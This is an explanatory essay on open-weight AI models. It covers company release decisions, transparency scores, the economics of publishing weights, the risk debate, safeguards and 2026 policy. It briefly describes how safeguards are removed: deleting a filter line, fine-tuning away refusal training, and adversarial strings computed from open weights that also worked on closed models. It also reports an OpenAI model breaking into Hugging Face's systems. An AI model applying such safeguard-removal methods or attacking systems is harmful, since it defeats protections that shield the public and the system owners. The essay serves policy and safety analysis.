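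The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly Stanford University study, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models.

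Part of the fall comes from changes in the index, which in 2025 added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding companies can't explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, although Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* cautions that the criteria changed too. The index is therefore moderate evidence of growing secrecy across the industry, and weaker evidence about the three leaders.

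A company can publish weights and still disclose little else. Meta's score of 31 was for Llama 4, which anyone could download. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, OpenAI and Google submitted reports on their closed models, while the index's staff had to compile the reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, both open-weight models. Disclosure may depend more on a company's business model than on whether it publishes weights. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how developers build their models. This may be because business customers ask for more documentation.

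### Google's best models

Cottier was 65% confident that Google would publish fewer of its best language models. Google had released the weights of the 11-billion-parameter T5 in 2019 and those of the much larger Switch Transformer in 2021, but not those of LaMDA or PaLM.

This forecast has come true. Google keeps the weights of its leading models, Gemini, but since 2024 has released those of a separate line of smaller models, Gemma. This was not difficult to predict, because Google had already withheld the weights of its two most recent large models when Cottier made the forecast. Gemma also shows that a company can release some models' weights while keeping those of the models it most wants to sell.

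### How long would reactive openness last?

Cottier also expected some developers to keep releasing models in reaction to others' secrecy for at least five years, or until about December 2027. He based this on two predictions. He was 70% confident that at least one developer willing to spread its models would stay no more than a year behind the best results, and 80% confident that people without access to the best models would remain frustrated enough to persuade such a developer to help them. If the two predictions are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

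With a year to go, the forecast looks right. Open-weight models were two to eight months behind the best closed ones in most estimates from 2026, well within his one-year limit. This was a harder prediction than the one about Google, because Meta had needed about two years to produce its copy of GPT-3.

Cottier was less accurate about who would do it. He named Meta as a possible source, but Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models since early 2025. In October 2026, Nathan Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than any Western one, leaving aside two American models released that week (Lambert 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

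Cottier thought this kind of openness would more likely than not shrink substantially after the five years, because either the leading developers would get too far ahead for anyone to match, or their followers would decide that such powerful models were too dangerous to release. The leaders have not pulled that far ahead, but Meta has begun to cite similar safety concerns as reasons for not releasing its best models.

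### Meta's changes of course

| Date | Model | Weights | Place among Meta's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Public | Best |
| Spring 2026 | Muse Spark | Private | Best |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public | Small enough for a laptop |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Private | Best |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public, with commercial limits | Below Muse Wonder |

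In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing Llama did not reduce the company's revenue, because Meta did not depend on selling access to AI models (Fortune, 2025). But a year later he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company then launched Muse Spark as a closed model and offered some partners a private preview, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*.

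In its September 2026 edition, Mozilla mentions that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the previous six weeks, but doesn't name it. The lab was almost certainly Meta, which released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg wrote in an essay that day that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models" now that its new AI lab was running, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

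*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg justified openness by warning that a few companies or governments might come to control advanced AI. He said that most other laboratories were building it for institutions rather than individuals. He also wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

Zuckerberg's essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times, but PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that it leaves out the business that pays for Meta's AI research. Nolan infers other motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness could set Meta apart from those companies, reassure investors and win political support. These motives are compatible with the ones Zuckerberg gave, and nothing in his essay rules them out.

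Muse Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta had on the market when the company promised to release the model's weights. Meta released them 66 days later under the name Muse Spark Open. Three days before that release, it had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg said "brings us to the frontier" (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, said the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

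Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the published model had extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. In August Zuckerberg had promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and could check whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Security may therefore be a real reason for keeping Muse Wonder's weights, but Meta also has a commercial reason to keep a model it can sell.

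### What other developers say

OpenAI returned to open weights a year before Meta did. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek-R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a public question session that he personally thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source was not the company's highest priority. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that August, Altman said he wanted people to build on free American technology based on democratic values. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights. The timing suggests that competition from DeepSeek influenced the decision to release gpt-oss, though Altman's January remark doesn't prove it.

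DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He thought that secrecy could protect a new technology only for a while, that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that a company's lasting advantage was the knowledge its team built up. He said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing and that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work. Cottier gave a similar explanation of why companies had published their designs. Liang also ran a hedge fund, which paid for DeepSeek's early research, so the company was under less pressure than most to earn money from its models.

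After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers gave reputation as the first reason for publishing the weights, since a closed model from a small company would have attracted much less notice. He also valued the work of outside programmers, who had compressed the model and adapted it to Apple computers within a day. His last reason was that publishing weights forces a company to make the model itself good, whereas a company that sells only a finished service can hide the model's faults behind other software. This was his own view, and Moonshot's managers may have had other reasons.

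Alibaba has moved in the opposite direction, launching Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with the company's earlier flagship models. But *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), an article on a Korean programmers' forum, notes that Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first model in the Max series with public weights. Alibaba may therefore have been returning to its usual practice after one exception.

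In its launch announcement, Alibaba gave no reason for keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max and promised only to publish smaller Qwen4 models. One possible motive is profit, since Alibaba sells access to the model through its own cloud service. It may also want to protect trade secrets, since competitors could more easily study the three parts of the network it redesigned if they had the weights. Safety is a third possible motive, since Alibaba removed training data that would have made the model better at cyberattacks. Profit and trade secrets fit Alibaba's business best.

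Amazon's release of Ergo in December fits its business too. The company rents out computers, and customers who download a model still need somewhere to run it. Like NVIDIA, Amazon can give away a model and earn money from the hardware that runs it. This is an inference from what Amazon sells. The company may also want its customers to depend less on competitors' models.

### Who pays for a model that anyone can download?

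A developer that publishes weights has to compete with hosting companies that paid nothing to train the model. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training and earns 10 cents on every million tokens it sells, after paying for chips and electricity. It has to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training, which is as many as Fireworks, one of the largest hosts, would process in 25 days at its August 2026 rate. A host with the same running costs could charge almost 10 cents less per million tokens and still make a profit.

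A developer with a popular model can reach this sum. But spending on the largest training runs is growing about threefold a year, so a developer that kept up would have to sell three times as many tokens each year or earn more on each one. DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August 2026, making output tokens 2.3 to 4.6 times more expensive. Mozilla calls this the first increase in the list price of an open model. DeepSeek can keep the higher prices only if other hosts cannot offer the same model for much less.

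Developers can limit the loss in several ways. They can sell access for a while before publishing the weights, though a gap of 12 days, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, is too short to earn much. They can publish small models and sell large ones, as Google does. They can also restrict commercial use. Meta says the licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms". Many developers can use the model free of charge, and others presumably have to negotiate with Meta.

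Some customers want weights for reasons other than price. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself after an OpenAI model broke into its systems. It used an open-weight model because the closed ones restrict cybersecurity work. Such customers may pay the developer for help running or adapting a model, but they can also pay a hosting company instead.

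A company's income from other businesses is a poor predictor of what it will release. Such income lets a company fund training for longer. Meta has advertising, and Amazon and Alibaba have cloud businesses, while Moonshot depends much more on selling its models and on its investors. Yet in November 2026 Moonshot published its best model and Alibaba did not.

### When a follower takes the lead

A company behind the leaders gives up little by publishing its weights, because customers who want the best model are already buying from someone else. In return, it gets attention and outside help. Once its model is among the best, publishing the weights lets other companies sell what customers would otherwise have bought from it. The same reasoning applies to distillation. In his August essay, Zuckerberg defended the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe", a principle that benefits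 a company more when its competitors have better models.

OpenAI fits this pattern, since it published GPT-2 in full and withheld GPT-3 when it began selling access. Meta fits only in part. It withheld Muse Wonder when it believed it had caught up, but it had also withheld Muse Spark in the spring, when its models still trailed. Alibaba did not have the lead either. Qwen4-Max came first in only four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published, and it scored 48.5 on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. In 2026 both companies seem to have been protecting the best model they had to sell, regardless of how it compared with competitors' models.

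DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept publishing their strongest models while trailing the leading developers. None of the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison was the best in the world when its weights came out. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not close its models. Zuckerberg made a similar commitment for Meta that year but began to qualify it in 2025.

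## Should the spread of model weights be limited?

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. Some researchers argue that a few future models will be too dangerous to publish, and that governments should be ready to prevent their release. Others think such limits would leave a few companies in control of AI without making anyone much safer.

### The case for limits

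Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but they worry that later models might help people make biological weapons or attack electricity grids. They argue that for some of those models, the risks of publishing weights may outweigh the benefits, at least until society has better defences.

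One reason to limit the spread of model weights is that a developer can't undo a release. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. People usually want updates to ordinary software because the updates protect them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

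Users can also remove safeguards. Deleting one line of code switched off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects it only a little better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo this training, and that an attacker can get the model to write the examples. Modifying a very large model takes skill and expensive hardware, but one team can do it and publish the result for everyone else. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Zhipu, which publishes weights itself, so companies that sell closed models are not the only ones giving this warning.

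Open weights can also expose closed models to attack. Seger and colleagues describe a method of using open models' weights to calculate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The method also worked against GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private.

Supporters of openness often point to ordinary software, where publishing the code usually helps defenders more than attackers because more people look for flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues doubt that this holds for advanced AI. They use an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which compares attackers and defenders on five points:

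- whether they would have got the knowledge anyway
- how well they can use it
- how many more people would work on defences after publication
- whether good fixes exist
- how easily the fixes reach everyone who needs them

A software patch usually closes a hole completely, and many computers install it automatically. But researchers often don't know why an AI model behaves badly, and their fixes tend to be partial. Seger and colleagues conclude that publishing advanced models probably favours attackers more than publishing software does. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance varies by model and use.

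Cottier was more concerned with how the spread of models would affect the race to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. When developers share what they know, the leader can build it sooner and more competitors can stay close behind. The leader may then spend less time on safety because of the competition.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence that publishing weights in particular causes such haste. GPT-3 prompted other companies to build similar models even though OpenAI had kept the weights private. Tse and colleagues left the risk of humans losing control of AI out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open weights increase that risk.

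### What Cottier proposed

Cottier believed GPT-3-like models spread slowly because training cost a lot and the owners of existing models kept the weights private. He thought anyone who wanted to slow the spread of later models should concentrate on compute, because he expected progress to keep depending on it and considered it easier to control than data or methods. He left the details to others because researchers had already studied controls on compute.

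For data, Cottier proposed that developers stop publishing large new datasets. An owner could instead offer structured access, letting others train models on the data without receiving a copy. For methods, he suggested that the leading developers privately discuss the risks of disclosing important discoveries. He guessed that these discussions had a 20% chance (range 1% to 50%) of leading them to publish one fewer discovery a year as important as DeepMind's cheaper training method. He also wanted these developers to spend more on protecting their research from theft, and generally supported structured access for the most capable models. He thought his proposals on data and methods were probably worth carrying out, but wanted more research on them first.

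The proposal about methods looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Google and OpenAI, two of the companies Cottier hoped to persuade, have since become more secretive for their own reasons. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods and weights, and an agreement among American laboratories would not bind them. Chinese developers have also come within months of the leaders with far less compute. Controls on chips may still have slowed them, but nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without them.

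### The case for release

Many arguments for publishing weights concern who can check a model and decide how it behaves. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that only the developer of a closed model decides what it may say, whereas people with the weights can choose differently. Outside researchers can also examine an open model more thoroughly and keep a copy for later tests. Some research is impossible with a closed model's safeguards in place. For example, one group needed a model without filters to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

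Open weights also lower the cost of competing. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at cloud prices in February 2024. A startup that builds its product on Llama 2 avoids that expense. But it still has to buy or rent chips, and Kapoor and colleagues don't expect open weights to reduce the dominance of the few companies that make them.

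They also suggest that open models could make failures less widespread. If thousands of products depend on the same closed model, one flaw can affect them all, whereas customising open models may produce more variety. Tse and colleagues worry that developers will instead build many products on a few popular open models and copy their flaws. The popularity of Alibaba's Qwen as a starting point suggests that this concern is justified.

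Defenders can also benefit from open weights. They can run a model on their own computers, adapt it to their systems and use it for security work that a closed service might refuse. Hugging Face's defence against a break-in is one example. It shows that restrictions on closed models can get in the way of legitimate security work, but not whether defenders gain more than attackers overall.

Public supporters of openness have made broader claims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the benefits for "progress, safety, economic development, and cultural diversity are overwhelming". It also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments would require licences. Those companies do have a commercial interest, as Meta did in openness, but that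 doesn't settle whether they are right about the danger.

Seger and colleagues accept many of the benefits but think developers can provide them in other ways. A developer can give auditors private access to the weights, release a model in stages, or pay members of the public to report dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tried paying for reports about ChatGPT and received more than 1,500, but few contained anything its own testers didn't already know. All these alternatives also depend on the developer's cooperation, whereas anyone with the weights can keep testing for as long as they like.

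AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, weigh proven risks against benefits, and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Seger and colleagues also want evidence before a model is released, because waiting for proof of harm is risky when nobody can withdraw the model.

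### How to measure what a release adds

A published model may give a criminal nothing that a search engine, an older program or a closed model doesn't already offer. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the additional risk that a release creates for society. The table shows how they applied their six-step test in February 2024 to finding flaws in software and to making sexual images of real people without their consent.

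| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| Existing risk | Hackers already have automated tools | Older software can do it; one chatbot produced over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Defenders use similar tools and pay people to report flaws | Websites can remove images, but the software is widespread |
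| Evidence of added risk | No known success by attackers using open models | Non-experts can now make images of a chosen person, and have caused real harm |
| Ease of new defences | Models can help defenders too | Hard, because the image generators run on phones and laptops |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on using models that are already public |

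Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for the images. The test is useful because it separates these cases, although the developer loses control of the weights in both. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out steps of the test or covered them only partly. Those studies may still be right about the danger, but they do not show on their own that open weights increased it.

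The test doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Its results also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from software flaws as low, assuming that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Kimi K3's success in a simulated attack on a company network is a good reason to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't prove that the added risk is now high, since defenders have better models too.

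The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, every release can look safe while the total risk grows. If each of 20 successive models increases the risk of some attack by 5% over the one before, the risk ends up at 1.05^20 ≈ 2.7 times its original level.

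Companies can also use each other's models as the baseline. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. This makes sense for a single decision, since a safeguard does less good when people can easily avoid it by using another model. But if every company follows this policy, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

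OpenAI used a marginal-risk test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For hacking, they trained it on security contests in which a program has to break into a system. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. The researchers concluded that the release would add little harm.

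This is a better test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, because it includes what a skilled attacker could do. But OpenAI tested its own product, and the result applies only to gpt-oss and the models that existed at the time. Few other developers seem to do as much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four of its own standards. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

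### Evidence of misuse

The clearest documented harm from open weights comes from image generators, which people have used to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Researchers know more about what language models could do than about what criminals have done with them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that people had fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to stop refusing them. This shows that some people want such models, but not how much damage the models have done.

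In some cases users may not need to remove any safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models in these fields, so it may have been more useful to a criminal than Claude Opus 4.7.

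Developers can't see how people use a downloaded model, but they can watch for abuse of similar closed models, examine altered versions that people publish, and share reports of incidents. Tse and colleagues recommend all three but concede that they leave large gaps. The lack of well-documented attacks with open language models is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### Safeguards built in before release

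A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous things by removing the relevant texts from its training data. Someone who wants the missing knowledge then has to teach it to the model, instead of just undoing its refusals. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable safeguards. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had made safe after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

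Filtering the training data also has limits. A user can put the missing information in the prompt or let the model look it up. Researchers also don't know exactly which texts give a model which abilities, so they can't be sure what to remove.

Moonshot filtered material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made. This fits the British AI Security Institute's finding that K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as a leading closed model from June. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular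 pathogen more infectious.

Developers have had less success with safeguards added later. "Unlearning" methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but often only hide it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. Some researchers train dangerous abilities into a separate part of the network, which the developer can leave out when it publishes the rest. So far they have shown this only in small models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and notes how little research there has been on safety tools for open-weight models.

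A developer can also control the timing of a release. Zhipu first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security companies, then offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for more of this "selective openness" between fully closed and fully open release. Staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws the model finds in their software, and lets the developer cancel publication if the tests go badly. The earlier restrictions offer no protection once the weights are published.

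Tse and colleagues want developers to hold open-weight models to stricter limits than closed ones. They propose that developers release a model only in stages or to selected users if it is close to a dangerous level of ability, and suspend the release if it crosses that level. They would also adjust the limits to how well a society can cope, so a country with good cyber defences could accept a more capable model. Limits that vary by country seem hard to apply, because people in every country can download the same file.

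### Laws and policies up to late 2026

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open weights that President Joe Biden had requested in an executive order. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for particular risks and prepare to act if they appeared. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

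The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models have to test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, even if the weights are public.

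Some of the strongest open-weight models may be close to this threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would reach 10^25 FLOP after 10^25 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, and the same amount would put K3 just below the threshold. A company that significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can itself become legally responsible for it. However, the law is much easier to enforce against companies that do business in Europe than against anonymous users.

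In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules. It also recommends that developers tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and list forbidden uses. According to Tse and colleagues, these are recommendations, and they don't prevent a company from publishing a powerful model.

The American debate has mostly been about Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Officials also discussed making American companies that host Chinese models liable if someone compromised them. These plans failed because other officials feared they would harm innovation, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying Axios's reporting. After Moonshot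 launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, officials preferred to discourage the use of Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing rules and security warnings. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

That month 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", as David Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. The companies argued that the United States needs open models that developers around the world can use. Many of them benefit when models are free. For example, Nvidia sells chips to run the models and Hugging Face hosts them.

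OpenAI did not sign at first, and according to Prior, both it and Anthropic had been lobbying for tighter restrictions. OpenAI signed within days, after Sam Altman said he wanted the United States to win with both open and closed models. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed by 27 July. Amazon can't have opposed open weights altogether, since it published the weights of Ergo in December. Some researchers objected to restrictions for a different reason. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House, worried that researchers would lose access to Chinese models they needed for their work.

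On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing models before release. Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. American open-weight models were exempt, though the government might review them later if their abilities improved sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), so outsiders know it only through such reports.

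The exemption makes sense if officials care only about the most capable models, because American open-weight models are months behind closed ones. It makes less sense if they want to prevent irreversible mistakes, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. The framework also leaves out Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, although American officials have tested several after release.

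The government's wider plans for open weights remained vague. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House technology strategy published in August names 15 critical areas, including AI, but never mentions open weights. The strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete, so the omission may mean little. Late that month, officials were still considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

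Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by 15 October the US government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a combination of limits on government purchases, support for American open models and companies' defences against distillation.

### Measures that could still work once similar weights are public

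A country that forbids its own developers to publish weights can do little about models that are already available. If the United States had stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, people could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on general tests. Banning Chinese models would stop law-abiding American companies from using them, but not criminals or people in other countries. Such a ban could reduce the risk of hidden flaws in American systems, but it would hardly prevent misuse.

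Limits have more effect on a model that would be the first of its kind, because nobody can yet download an equivalent. Delaying its release delays everyone's access to its abilities. The developers with the most compute are likely to reach new abilities first, as Pilz and colleagues argue, and most of them keep their best models' weights private. If they report dangerous abilities promptly, governments and software makers have months to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

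Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of a model's weights, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical goods and the largest models need several to run. A shortage of chips would make it harder to train a successor or run thousands of copies for a large campaign of cyberattacks. It would do much less to stop someone who needs only a few answers, because that person can rent a server for an hour. Decentralised training could also weaken controls on compute, although Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant.

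Companies that host models can check their customers' identities, watch for misuse and remove versions altered to cause harm. Tse and colleagues regard these companies as the main remaining point of control after a release. Such checks could stop many unskilled users, who mostly depend on hosts to run the largest models, but not a well-equipped group that already has a copy. People can also share weights without a host, as they did with LLaMA.

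Other defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses, so they don't depend on keeping weights secret. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences. Software makers can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and social networks can take down sexual images made without the subject's consent. Each of these defences covers only one kind of harm and needs money and maintenance.
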